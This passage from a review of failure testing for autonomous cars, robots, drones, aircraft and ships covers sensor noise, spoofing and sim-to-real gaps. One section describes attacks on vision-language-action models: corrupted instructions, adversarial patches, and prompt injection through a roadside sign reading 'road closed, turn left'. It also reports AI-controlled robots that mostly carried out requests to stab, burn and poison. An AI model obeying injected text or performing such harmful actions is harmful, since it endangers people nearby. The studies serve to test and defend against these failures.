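Fusion helps least when one cause affects both sensors. Tian and colleagues found that strong light did much more harm when it both overexposed the camera and saturated the LiDAR, because neither sensor could provide the data the other had lost. If glare caused all the misses in the two-sensor example above and always blinded both sensors together, the car would miss 1% of objects instead of 0.01%.

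## Failures found in end-to-end driving models and robots

Because an end-to-end model has no object list, a tester can't make it miss a stopped van for exactly 1.5 seconds. The tester has to thicken the fog, blur the lens or stick a printed patch on the van, and then see whether the car still brakes. Testers can control the fog but not the error it causes, since the same fog may hide the van in one frame and not in the next.

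A vision-language-action model (VLA) can also write an explanation, which can help the tester work out what went wrong. If the car hits the van and the explanation mentions a clear road, the model probably missed the van. If the explanation mentions a van parked beside the lane, the model probably detected the van but misjudged its position. If it mentions slowing down for a van ahead, the image was probably good enough and the error came later. These inferences assume that the explanation reflects how the model chose its path, which is uncertain.

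### Noise, darkness and fog

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), who both work at NVIDIA, tested the company's driving VLA, Alpamayo R1, in *Lost in Fog*. The model uses camera images and the car's recent motion to predict where the car should be at 64 moments over the next 6.4 seconds. It also writes a short explanation, for example that the car is slowing down because the vehicle ahead is braking.

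The researchers ran the model on 1,996 recorded driving scenes, first with clean images and then with eight alterations. Four added random noise, from ordinary sensor grain to the severe noise a camera produces in the dark. Two changed the brightness to 40% or 160% of the original. Two added fog that reduced visibility to about 500 or 100 metres. All the alterations imitate natural conditions, and none was designed to fool this particular model.

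With clean images, the predicted positions were on average 2.00 metres from the car's recorded positions. The table gives the increase in that error, the share of explanations with at least one changed word, and the share of paths that differed noticeably from those predicted with clean images.

| Alteration | Increase in average error | Explanations changed | Paths moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight noise | 0.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
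| Darkness | 0.05 m | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Light fog | 0.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Excess brightness | 0.06 m | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Moderate noise | 0.07 m | 35.0% | 48.5% |
| Dense fog | 0.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| Heavy noise | 0.15 m | 45.4% | 61.0% |
| Severe noise | 0.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |

Noise moves the model's predicted paths much more than the average error shows. If noise shifts a path from one metre left of the recorded one to one metre right of it, the path has moved two metres but its error is the same as before. Judged by average error alone, even severe noise looks fairly harmless. The model's error under severe noise was 2.30 metres, far below the 6.32 metres for a simple prediction that the car keeps its speed and goes straight on.

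The average also mixes easy scenes with dangerous ones. The error grew most when the car had to obey a stop signal (by up to 0.36 metres) or follow another vehicle (by up to 0.34 metres). With clean images, the model had done best at vehicle following.

Some of the changed explanations describe mistakes that would worry a tester. In one scene with severe noise, the model's explanation changed from keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead to keeping its lane because nothing needed attention. Of the changed explanations, 98.9% had a different action word or referred to a different object, so few were harmless rewordings. The wording did not become more cautious when the images got worse.

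Some of the changes in the explanations may be due to chance, because the model picks its words partly at random. Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the random seed before each run so that identical images would give identical output, but a tiny change in the image can still change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. Slight noise barely affected the error but changed 18.1% of explanations. Running the clean images again with different seeds would show how often the explanation changes without noise.

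### How far the paths moved

The main result of *Lost in Fog* is that the path moved by 21.8 metres on average when the explanation changed, and by 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. These aren't distances on the road. If *d*₁ to *d*₆₄ are the distances between matching positions on the two paths, the study's measure is

*D* = √(*d*₁² + … + *d*₆₄²).

If every position moves by the same distance *d*, then *D* = 8*d*, because the square root of 64 is 8. Dividing by eight gives a typical shift of about 2.7 metres per position when the explanation changed and 0.5 metres when it didn't. The ratio between the two is still 5.3.

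The same correction applies to the last column of the table, which counts paths with *D* above 5 metres. A *D* of 5 metres corresponds to a typical shift of only about 0.6 metres. Priyadershi and Frtunikj say this is enough to cross several lanes at highway speed, which seems overstated. Even if the gap between the paths grew steadily from zero, it would reach about 1.1 metres at the end.

A *D* of 21.8 metres is more serious. If the gap grew steadily, the paths would end 4.7 metres apart, which is wider than a typical lane. But *D* treats sideways and forward movement alike, and a car at 50 km/h covers 4.7 metres in a third of a second, so the difference might just be slightly later braking.

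The test was also open-loop, so it can't show whether a car following the altered path would have corrected itself or drifted further off course. The noise changed with every frame, unlike mud on a lens, which stays in place.

### Explanation change as a warning signal

Since paths tended to move when explanations changed, Priyadershi and Frtunikj asked whether a changed explanation could serve as an alarm. Their figures work out as follows per 1,000 scenes.

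| | Slight noise | Severe noise |
|---|---|---|
| Paths that moved | 188 | 706 |
| … with a changed explanation (alarm) | 148 | 447 |
| … with the same explanation (missed) | 40 | 259 |
| False alarms | 33 | 80 |

With slight noise, this is a good alarm. It catches 79% of the paths that moved, and 82% of its warnings are correct, compared with 19% for a random alarm. With severe noise, it misses more than a third of the paths that moved. The researchers point out that 85% of its warnings are still correct, but a random alarm would now be right 71% of the time. They suggest that when the images are very poor, the language part of the model falls back on common phrases that sound reasonable, while the path gets worse.

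The paper also reports a correlation of 0.99 between explanation changes and path movement, based on averages for each of the eight alterations. For individual scenes the correlation is 0.53, which is more relevant to an alarm that has to judge one scene at a time.

This alarm can't run in a car as it stands, because on a real road there is no clean copy of the image to compare with. Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose comparing explanations from one moment to the next, or training a small model to spot suspicious ones, but they tested neither. In a simulator the tester has the clean copy, but can then detect a change by comparing the two paths directly, without the explanation. The explanation is more useful for sorting the failures afterwards, for example by separating cars that lost track of the vehicle ahead from cars that misread a traffic light.

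### Attacks on the cameras of a moving car

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) ran closed-loop tests on two end-to-end models, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a busy 1,130-metre route in CARLA. The tests altered the camera images but not the data from LiDAR or any other sensor.

One attack blurred the images, the way sound waves can when they disturb a camera's stabiliser. Another added coloured strips like those caused by electromagnetic interference. The third added faint patterns designed to make detectors register phantom objects. The simulator ran at 20 frames a second, and the researchers altered every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame.

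The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation. Hitting a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, and hitting a pedestrian by 0.5.

| Attack | Frames altered | Transfuser's score | Interfuser's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur | Every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur | Every fourth | 18 | 26.1 |
| Blur | Every eleventh | 36 | 70 |
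| Severe interference | Every frame | 0.3 | 60 |
| Severe interference | Every fourth | 100 | 12.6 |
| Severe interference | Every eleventh | 21.6 | 100 |

Constant camera blur ruined both models' driving, even though the LiDAR data were still correct. In a modular car, an engineer can change the rule that decides which sensor to trust. These models instead learned how to combine their sensors during training, and what they learned did not compensate for the blur.

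The results for interference are much harder to explain. Transfuser completed the route perfectly with every fourth frame altered but did badly with only every eleventh altered. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the result depends on whether the strips cover something important, but chance could also explain it. The scores are exact products of the penalties (36 is 100 × 0.6 × 0.6, or two collisions with vehicles), so each probably comes from a single run. In dense traffic, a slightly different start can change which vehicles the car meets.

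Interfuser's score without an attack is also a poor baseline, because the model drove so cautiously that it ran out of time after 74% of the route. Some attacked runs finished the route and scored higher. Sahu and colleagues credit Interfuser's separate safety controller for its smaller losses under attack, but the same controller also made it slow.

With severe interference in every frame, Transfuser covered only 0.26% of the route, about three metres, and committed no recorded violations. This was one of the worst scores, but Transfuser would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only collisions and traffic violations.

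The same paper presents a detector that identifies altered images by comparing overlapping views from three cameras and two successive frames. Unlike the explanation alarm, it doesn't need a clean copy of the image. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, but those contained the same three attacks it had trained on.

### A phantom that the camera contradicted

Srinivasan, Patapati and colleagues (2025), in *DURA-CPS*, tested a planner that falls between the modular and end-to-end designs. The planner, a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 language model, receives camera images and a written summary of nearby objects, then chooses a manoeuvre such as waiting or accelerating. Because the summary works like an object list, the researchers could add a phantom object to it without changing the images.

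The planner had to cross an intersection without traffic lights in CARLA, with 15 runs of each scenario. It consistently reacted to the phantom, often by braking at once. The camera images contradicted the phantom, so the planner had the information it needed to reject it. It also had a view of the scene from outside the car, which a real car would lack. A separate safety monitor judged at least one of the planner's decisions unsafe in 13 of the 15 runs with the phantom, compared with one of the 15 without it.

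In another scenario, the researchers falsified the movement of a real oncoming car to make it seem aggressive. The planner usually waited far longer than necessary. In three of the 15 runs (20%), it never accepted a gap and waited until the simulation timed out. Three runs ended in a collision, compared with one in similar traffic without the deception. With only 15 runs, a count of three is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 48%.

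The collision figures also reflect the effect of an emergency brake, which took over whenever the monitor judged a decision unsafe. Srinivasan and colleagues report that the brake often prevented a crash, so the planner alone would probably have crashed more often. Repeating the runs with the brake switched off would show how much more often.

### Corrupted instructions and misleading signs

A VLA usually takes written instructions as well as images, so text can mislead it too. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) left the images unchanged and corrupted the instructions given to Alpamayo 1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5. They scrambled words, changed capital letters and added typing errors, much as a poor speech-recognition system might. These errors don't misrepresent the street, so they aren't strictly deceptive inputs, but they test how easily the model's driving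 changes for no good reason.

In open-loop tests, the researchers tried up to 100 corrupted versions of each instruction. With Alpamayo 1, they changed the targeted part of the explanation in 76% to 89% of cases, depending on the part, and made the path at least a metre worse in 34%. Both results were less common with Alpamayo 1.5, which has had further training by reinforcement learning.

The models then drove through 50 reconstructed scenes in AlpaSim, with one random corruption at each step and no searching. The car strayed from its course in 72% of scenes with Alpamayo 1 and 48% with Alpamayo 1.5. These rates are higher than those in the open-loop tests, although the attack was weaker. The two tests measure success differently, and a closed-loop test also gives small errors time to accumulate.

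Straying doesn't always lead to a crash, and the corruptions caused Alpamayo 1 to crash about three or four more times across the 50 scenes. Some of the straying may be due to chance, because AlpaSim runs vary even with clean instructions. Teymoorianfard and colleagues subtract the deviation in a clean run, but a second clean run might also have strayed further than the first.

Words can also reach the model through the camera. A VLA contains a language model that may be able to read a shop sign, a poster or the back of a lorry, whereas a conventional detector sorts signs into a fixed set of types and ignores most other writing. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), VLAs inherit the weaknesses of language models, including prompt injection, in which a model treats text in its input as an instruction. A roadside board with the words "road closed, turn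 left" might therefore affect the car's path even if the road is plainly open.

To test whether the words on a board make a car turn, an engineer can run the simulated scene with the board, then repeat the run with the same letters in a meaningless order. If the car turns only when the words make sense, it is responding to their meaning. If it turns both times, the board itself is probably the problem, perhaps because it looks like a barrier.

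Hostile instructions had little effect on Alpamayo 1 when Teymoorianfard and colleagues typed them clearly into its text input. This result may not hold for words in a camera image, which reach the model by a different route.

### Robot arms

Most deliberate attacks on VLAs have targeted robot arms rather than cars. Li and colleagues describe the image encoder, which turns camera images into numbers for the language model, as the main entry point for altered images. They also note that many robot models produce a series of movements from one observation. If an arm carries out 20 movements before the model receives another image, a single bad image can affect all 20.

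*Phantom Menace*, presented at AAAI in 2026, studied attacks on the sensors of VLAs. *TRAP*, from March 2026, used adversarial patches to redirect a VLA's reasoning, and Teymoorianfard and colleagues report that this also changed the robot's actions. The attackers needed full access to the model to design the patches, which is realistic if the model is openly published but not if a company keeps it private.

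Ordinary changes in a robot's surroundings can make it fail. Priyadershi and Frtunikj cite *Eva-VLA* (2025), which varied physical conditions such as table height and lighting angle and found failure rates above 60%. In most such studies, though, a failure means that the robot didn't complete its task, whether it dropped a block or picked up a knife instead of a spoon.

Robocurve, which publishes safety tests for AI-controlled robots, examines harmful actions directly. Its RoboSpoof test concerns altered camera images. Antipov (2026), in *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож*, reports that visual tricks sometimes worked even on the most cautious of five AI systems. The article's headline describes a robot that grabs a knife because of one blurred spot in the camera image.

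An earlier Robocurve test, RoboHarm, makes such results harder to interpret. In September 2026, three AI models controlling real two-armed robots were asked to carry out five deliberately hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. If a robot would do something dangerous with a clear view, the fact that it does the same with a blurred view is not evidence that the blur deceived it. A fair test of deception has to start with tasks that the robot refuses, or does safely, when it can see clearly.

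### Whether the explanation causes the action

Alpamayo's explanation could change together with its path without influencing the path, because the same damaged image may affect both. Priyadershi and Frtunikj accept this and describe the link they found as a correlation. At an intersection where waiting and going are almost equally reasonable, a little noise could also flip the path and the explanation at the same time.

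Limiting the model to a single token of text, which effectively switched off the explanation, raised the average path error across clean and altered images from 2.06 to 2.33 metres. Writing an explanation therefore seems to help, but the path may not follow what the explanation says. The extra text gives the model more computation before it produces a path, and a model trained to write an explanation first may do worse simply because being cut off is unfamiliar. The benefit was about 0.30 metres with both clean images and severe noise, so the explanation gave no special protection against bad images.

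*ReasonBreak* provides evidence against a strong link between a model's explanation and its path. When Teymoorianfard and colleagues corrupted the instructions, the explanation often changed while the path stayed much the same, and sometimes the reverse happened. In the open-loop tests, attacks that changed Alpamayo 1's explanation overall lowered its predicted collision rate by 0.9 percentage points, while attacks that changed its path raised the rate by 5.8 points. With Alpamayo 1.5, changing the explanation overall did not affect the rate, but changing the object it mentioned raised the rate by about one point.

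*TRAP* suggests the opposite, since its patches changed a robot's actions through its reasoning. But a patch is also part of the image, so it could affect the actions directly.

A tester with full access to a model could separate the two effects by changing only the explanation. The tester would show the model a clear road, force it to write that a van has stopped ahead, and check whether it plans to slow down. The tester would then hide a real van in fog and force the model to write that the van is there. If the car brakes in both cases, the explanation influences the planned path, and a false explanation is dangerous in itself. If the forced text doesn't change the path, a sensible explanation is not evidence that the car will drive sensibly.

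## Failures found in aircraft, drones and ships

A self-driving car that receives doubtful data can usually slow down and stop. An aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air, and a drone with rotors can hover only while its motion readings are accurate enough to keep it level. A large ship needs a long distance to stop.

Position is also harder to check away from roads. A car can compare its satellite position with the lane markings and buildings on its map. A drone over open ground may have only satellite signals and inertial sensors, whose errors grow quickly. If an accelerometer reads too high by a constant *b*, the error in the estimated position after *t* seconds is

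½*bt*².

When *b* is 0.02 m/s², the error is 1 metre after ten seconds and 36 metres after a minute, unless a satellite fix corrects it. The drone might not break any safety rule during that minute. A safety margin based on the distance to obstacles therefore gives a search little guidance until the drone is far off course.

### Near mid-air collisions in a prototype avoidance system

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of a new system, ACAS X, using adaptive stress testing (AST), which learns to find likely failures. They looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

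The simulated sensors had no noise. AST instead varied how the simulated pilots flew, choosing changes of speed, turn and climb from a statistical model of US air traffic. The pilots followed ACAS X's instructions exactly, five seconds after a first instruction and three seconds after a later one.

Accurate readings can still mislead ACAS X, although this was not a test of false sensor data in the strict sense. The system cannot measure how fast another aircraft is climbing. It estimates this from a series of altitudes rounded to 25 feet, so a sudden manoeuvre can make the estimate wrong for a few seconds.

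The researchers searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, simulating each 2,000 times, and found near-collisions in 18. They found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. Random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters produced none in the same computing time. The researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to near-collisions, so these figures are not accident rates.

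Several near-collisions depended on the pilots' delay in following instructions. In one, ACAS X issued an instruction for the first aircraft to climb. Before its pilots responded, the two aircraft crossed in altitude, so the first aircraft climbed towards the second, which was now above it. ACAS X then reversed the instruction, but the pilots' delay in responding again left too little time to avoid the near-collision.

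Other cases required very unusual flying, such as a sudden dive towards a passing aircraft. The designers could make ACAS X intervene earlier in such cases, but it would then issue more unnecessary alerts.

The three-aircraft encounters exposed a weakness in the design. Each pair of aircraft exchanges messages so that they don't both climb or both descend. If one aircraft receives conflicting messages from the other two, it normally stays level while they go around it. In some encounters, all three received conflicting messages. ACAS X gave them all the same vertical speed, and they closed in on each other without gaining any vertical separation. The development team already knew about the problem and was working on it, as was the team responsible for TCAS, the older system ACAS X was designed to replace.

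Lee and colleagues also ran the two systems side by side in 2,700 encounters and kept the ten highest-scoring flights from each. They found 28 near-collisions that happened only with ACAS X and 39 that happened only with TCAS. These came from 10 and 22 encounters respectively, which is a fairer comparison because one encounter could produce up to ten of the near-collisions. ACAS X also did better in much larger random simulations, where it reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17% to 54%.

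The researchers reported their findings to the ACAS X team, and the results became part of the case for certification. The US standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018.

### One misled drone in a group

Drones that fly as a group share their positions, so a false position from one can make another crash. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, simulated this in groups of 5, 10 and 15 drones by shifting one drone's GPS position sideways by 5 or 10 metres. Many spoofing detectors ignore errors this small because normal GPS readings can be just as far off.

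Each drone in the group combines three velocities: one towards the destination, one away from obstacles and close neighbours, and one towards neighbours that are too far away. When the misled drone drifts to the right, its neighbour follows to keep the formation. If an obstacle is in the way, the velocity towards the formation can outweigh the velocity away from the obstacle, and the neighbour hits the obstacle. The misled drone doesn't crash, which makes the cause of the collision hard to identify.

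The search has to find how long the deception should last. If the neighbour passes the obstacle on the left without deception, and on the right when the deception lasts for the whole flight, some duration in between should send it straight into the obstacle. Yao and colleagues count the passing distance as negative on one side and positive on the other, and use bisection to find the duration at which it reaches zero. Bisection would not work without the sign, because the distance would be positive at both extremes.

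They tested two published control algorithms, with 100 missions for each combination in the table. The figures are the share of missions in which the search found at least one deception that made another drone crash or stop making progress.

| Control algorithm | Position error | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek | 5 m | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| Vicsek | 10 m | 49% | 65% | 94% |
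| Olfati-Saber | 5 m | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| Olfati-Saber | 10 m | 75% | 99% | 100% |

Larger groups were more vulnerable because they were denser and had less room to manoeuvre. The harmful deceptions lasted 8 seconds on average with the Vicsek algorithm and 1.15 seconds with Olfati-Saber. But the table does not show which algorithm is safer, because the Vicsek missions had one obstacle and the Olfati-Saber missions had fourteen.

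The figures also don't measure the chance that an arbitrary position error would cause a crash. With five drones and a 10-metre error, an earlier version of the search succeeded in 49% of Vicsek missions, while random testing succeeded in 8%. The simulated drones used only satellite positions to avoid collisions, whereas a drone with a camera or a distance sensor might notice the obstacle in time. The simulation also left out wind, which could disrupt a deception that depends on precise timing.

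### Errors in inertial sensors

False motion readings can bring down a drone much faster than false position readings can. In *A Comprehensive Study on Drones Resilience in the Presence of Inertial Measurement Unit Faults*, Khan, Ivaki and Madeira (2024) simulated ten missions over Valencia with the PX4 autopilot. Ninety seconds after take-off, they corrupted the accelerometer, the gyroscope (which measures rate of turn) or both. They used seven types of error, including frozen, random and zero readings, and each error lasted 2, 5, 10 or 30 seconds.

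When the error lasted 30 seconds, the drones completed only 22 of 210 missions. Some errors were nearly as harmful when they were short. With random gyroscope readings, the drones completed one of 40 missions across all four durations, so at least nine of the ten missions with a two-second error must have failed. Even in two seconds, PX4's stabilising controllers can act on hundreds of false readings. A frozen accelerometer was less harmful, and the drones completed 17 of 40 missions.

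Khan and colleagues counted a mission as incomplete if the drone crashed or switched to an emergency procedure, so a drone that detected the error and landed safely would count as a failure. *Avis* (2021) describes a tool for testing drone software with sensor failures. The tool avoids this problem by letting developers list certain responses as safe. It does not report a bug when a drone abandons its mission to return to its launch point, as long as the drone makes progress towards that point.

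The effect of an inertial error also depends on what the drone is doing. Mohan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *IMUFUZZER*, studied sound attacks, in which a loudspeaker shakes the tiny moving parts inside a sensor. They modelled the false reading as

*z*(*t*) = *x*(*t*) + *A* sin(2π*Ft* + *φ*),

where *x*(*t*) is the correct reading, and *A*, *F* and *φ* are the strength, frequency and phase of the disturbance. Their software searches for a harmful signal and a harmful flight path together. It changes the distances between waypoints, keeps the path on which the drone controls its movement worst, and then does the same with the angles of the turns.

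The search found 23 signals that caused mission failures in simulations of ArduPilot, another widely used autopilot. The researchers then played one sound at a real drone's gyroscope on three flights. The drone hovered and flew a straight route with only minor wobbles, but it crashed on a route with more changes of movement. Testing the signal only on a hovering drone would have missed this failure.

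These experiments provide little evidence about slow drift, because the longest error in Khan and colleagues' tests lasted half a minute and many of the errors were large. A small bias that pushes a drone off course over ten minutes would need a different test.

### Handing control to a pilot

When sensor data become unreliable, a drone may switch to a simpler flight mode that leaves more of the work to its pilot. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 accident that began this way. Unreliable satellite and compass signals caused a drone to switch from holding its position to only keeping itself level. The pilot did not notice the change at first and lost control, and the drone crashed.

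Chambers and colleagues built software that tests such changes of mode in simulation and can add satellite errors and compass interference. One of their tests shows that a handover can fail even when the sensors work. They had a pilot request manual control with position hold at different times during take-off. The request failed in every run when it came within the first second, in 65% of runs when it came between one and five seconds, and in none after that. The failures occurred while the autopilot was still in its initial stabilising mode. A test of false compass data should therefore continue after the error is detected, until the pilot has control.

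### Obstacles placed by search software

A drone can also choose a dangerous path when its sensors are accurate. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) describes an annual competition in which software places box-shaped obstacles in a 70-by-40-metre area. A simulated drone flies through the area using PX4-Avoidance, an obstacle avoidance program. The competition scores each set of tests by how close the drone comes to the obstacles and how much the tests differ from one another.

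*Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) shows that two boxes can be enough to make a flight difficult for a drone. The first box blocks the route, and the drone flies along its side because that keeps it pointing closest to the goal. After passing it, the drone turns back towards the goal and meets the second box, which is 1.75 times as long and at right angles to the first. The drone then has to make an S-shaped turn through the gap. If the drone perceives the boxes where they actually are, a collision points to a weakness in its planning.

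### Ships that change course

Ship software has to predict other vessels' positions several minutes ahead. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested this in a co-simulation, in which separate programs exchange data as they run. The simulated ship has programs for the hull, engine, rudder, autopilot, speed control and collision avoidance, and other programs supply wind and current. A manufacturer can provide any of these programs without revealing how it works.

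The collision avoidance program predicts how close each nearby ship will come if both vessels keep their course and speed. If *r* is the ship's own position relative to the other vessel and *v* is its relative velocity, the closest approach comes after a time

*t* = −(*r* · *v*)/(*v* · *v*),

at a distance of |*r* + *vt*|. If this distance is too small, the program cuts the throttle to half and turns right by a fixed angle. When several ships are a threat, it responds only to the one with the highest risk score.

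Sitorus and colleagues left the sensor data correct and changed the routes of two other ships. A version of AST could give each ship up to five new waypoints and turn it by up to 30 degrees at a time. Such a turn can quickly make the program's prediction wrong. For example, suppose a ship is heading north at 3 m/s, and another is 2 kilometres ahead and 500 metres to the right, heading south at the same speed. The program predicts that they will pass 500 metres apart. If the other ship turns 30 degrees towards the first ship's route, the predicted distance falls to about 35 metres.

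The search caused a collision in 68 of 100 traffic situations. It used a neural network with a memory of earlier observations, because the separate programs hide part of the simulation's state. A similar network without memory caused 58 collisions, but when the researchers repeated the training five times, the averages were close, at 66.8 with memory and 65.2 without. The results varied less with memory.

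The 68 collisions are weak evidence about real shipping. The other ships had no collision avoidance, and the researchers rewarded the search for steering them towards the ship under test. They scored the search on the same 100 situations they had used to train it, and did not compare it with random routes. They already knew that the avoidance program could respond to only one ship at a time.

They then changed the program to turn left instead of right, and the same search caused only 19 collisions, mainly because it had adapted to ships that turn right. After further training against both versions, the search caused collisions in 55 of 100 situations with each version. A fair comparison of two avoidance programs therefore requires training the search against both, and each full training run in this study took about five days or more.

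## Whether simulated failures predict real ones

When a simulated car hits a van, the tester learns something useful only if a real car would have hit it too. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, distinguishes false alarms, which are simulated failures that would not happen in reality, from the false confidence created when a simulator cannot produce a real failure.

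False alarms waste engineers' time, but they are fairly easy to expose because the tester can repeat the failing case on a test track. With false confidence, the tester has no failing case to repeat and would have to rerun many passed tests with a real vehicle until one failed.

### Sources of the two errors

Inaccurate vehicle physics can cause either error. In the earlier van example, the car brakes at 6 m/s², and perception can miss the van for up to 1.42 seconds without a crash. Suppose the real road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². It now needs 28 metres to stop instead of 19, and perception can miss the van for only 0.79 seconds. If perception misses the van for one second, the simulated car stops with 6.25 metres to spare, but the real one hits the van at 18 km/h. If the simulated car braked at 4 m/s² and the real one at 6 m/s², the same one-second miss would produce a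 false alarm, because only the simulated car would crash.

Simulated sensor data also differ from real data. A detector trained on real photographs may overlook a computer-drawn pedestrian, causing a failure that would not happen with a real one. The simulator may also leave out a reflection that would have hidden a real pedestrian, so the test misses a real failure. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports that participants from several companies found lighting, shadows and sensor effects costly or difficult to reproduce. They judged a simulator by its purpose, since one good enough for testing a planner may be unsuitable for testing perception. A tester who edits the object list directly can therefore ignore how well the simulator draws a street.

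The deceptive inputs also have to be modeled accurately. Tests that treat a detector's misses in each frame as independent can hide real failures, as in the stop-sign tests by Wang and colleagues. Deleting an object that a real detector would almost never miss can cause false alarms.

The behaviour of other road users matters most after the system has reacted. In simulators that replay recorded traffic, some rear-end collisions are false alarms because the car behind can't react. Tests can also miss real failures if the simulated people are too cooperative. Real pilots may respond late or not at all, and a search with obedient simulated pilots, like those in the ACAS X tests, can't find the near-collisions that result.

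Many studies try to narrow these gaps, but fewer measure whether doing so makes test results more accurate. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies and found that 76% proposed a way to reduce the gap. Only 61 of the 235 reported measurements in more than one of four categories: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. More realistic images alone don't show that a car will fail the same tests in the simulator as on the road.

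### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) ran the same cases in a simulator and on a track in Concord, California. A car driven by Baidu's Apollo software turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian began to cross, hesitated and walked on. On the track, a motor pulled a dummy pedestrian across the road on a small platform. For the simulator, the researchers built a detailed copy of the track from LiDAR scans and photographs. They added no false sensor data, so the experiment tested the simulator's accuracy in ordinary conditions.

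The researchers simulated 1,294 combinations of when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they waited. A run was unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian, which happened in 2% of cases. The researchers then tested seven cases on the track. Two had been unsafe in simulation, two clearly safe, and three marginal, meaning safe but with settings close to those of unsafe cases.

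| Case | Closest distance in simulation | Track runs | Closest distance on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 m | 4 | 2.06–6.19 m | 2 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 m | 4 | 1.58–3.24 m | 3 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 2 | 7.20–7.89 m | 0 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 5 | 3.40–14.38 m | 0 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 3 | 1.94–6.36 m | 1 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 3 | 2.79–8.50 m | 0 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 2 | 6.36–9.00 m | 0 |

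Of the eight track runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation, five (62.5%) were unsafe, and one of those ended in a collision. Of the 15 runs of the other cases, 14 (93.3%) were safe. The simulator was therefore useful for choosing track tests, since cases that were unsafe in simulation led to unsafe track runs about nine times as often as the others. But the samples are small, and even if every run counts as independent, the 95% confidence intervals are 24% to 91% for the first rate and 68% to 99.8% for the second.

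The 93.3% is also less reassuring than it looks. Of the 1,294 simulated cases, about 26 were unsafe and 1,268 were safe. If the track rates applied to all of them, about 16 of the unsafe cases and 85 of the safe ones would fail on the track, so most real failures would come from cases that had passed in simulation. The 85 is probably too high, because two-thirds of the "safe" track runs used marginal cases and the clearly safe cases never failed. Still, when nearly every simulated test passes, even a small failure rate among the passing cases can produce most of the real failures.

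The simulated margin predicted the real one poorly. The near miss at 1.94 metres came from a case with the second-largest distance in simulation. Some of the difference arose because the track equipment required a person to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. Fremont and colleagues also list satellite positioning errors, sparser simulated LiDAR points and the different computers that ran Apollo as causes.

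To remove the effect of the dummy's timing, the researchers simulated four track runs five more times each, using the actual timings from the track. The average gap between the real and simulated paths was 0.90 to 1.39, on a scale that combines metres and seconds. The average gap between repeated simulations of the same run was 0.17 to 0.37, so random variation between simulations explains only part of the difference. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't properly model a slight uphill slope. The simulator always gives the same output for the same input, so the variation between repeated simulations came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

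Runs of the same case also went wrong for different reasons. The collision happened after Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another unsafe run of that case, Apollo detected the pedestrian but planned badly. Planning was the likely cause of four of the six unsafe track runs, usually because Apollo kept switching between giving way and going first. If engineers compare only the outcomes of simulated and real runs, they may treat failures with different causes as a match and then repair the wrong part.

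Such comparisons are rare partly because they take a lot of work. Eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half-day to do about 25 runs. At that pace, running each of the 1,294 cases once would take about 26 days.

### One small car tested in four ways

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, separated errors in vehicle motion from errors in sensor data. Their small robotic car, equipped with a camera and a depth sensor, drove around indoor tracks with obstacles. They tested a modular system and an end-to-end model in four arrangements.

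| Arrangement | Sensor data | Vehicle motion |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Simulated | Real |
| Mixed reality | Real, with virtual objects added | Real |
| Real-world test | Real | Real |

In the vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed-reality tests, motion-capture cameras tracked the car 100 times a second and sent its position to the simulator, which drew the scene from that position. Simulation and vehicle-in-the-loop testing both use simulated sensor data, so a difference between their results points to vehicle motion as the cause. A difference between vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed-reality results points to the sensors.

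Pure simulation understated how much the car's behaviour varied in reality. Putting a real car in the loop made its motion more realistic, but of the three arrangements, only mixed reality reproduced the failures seen in real-world tests. Unrealistic sensor data changed the driving more than unrealistic motion did. This is a problem for deceptive testing because many deceptions act through details of the sensor data.

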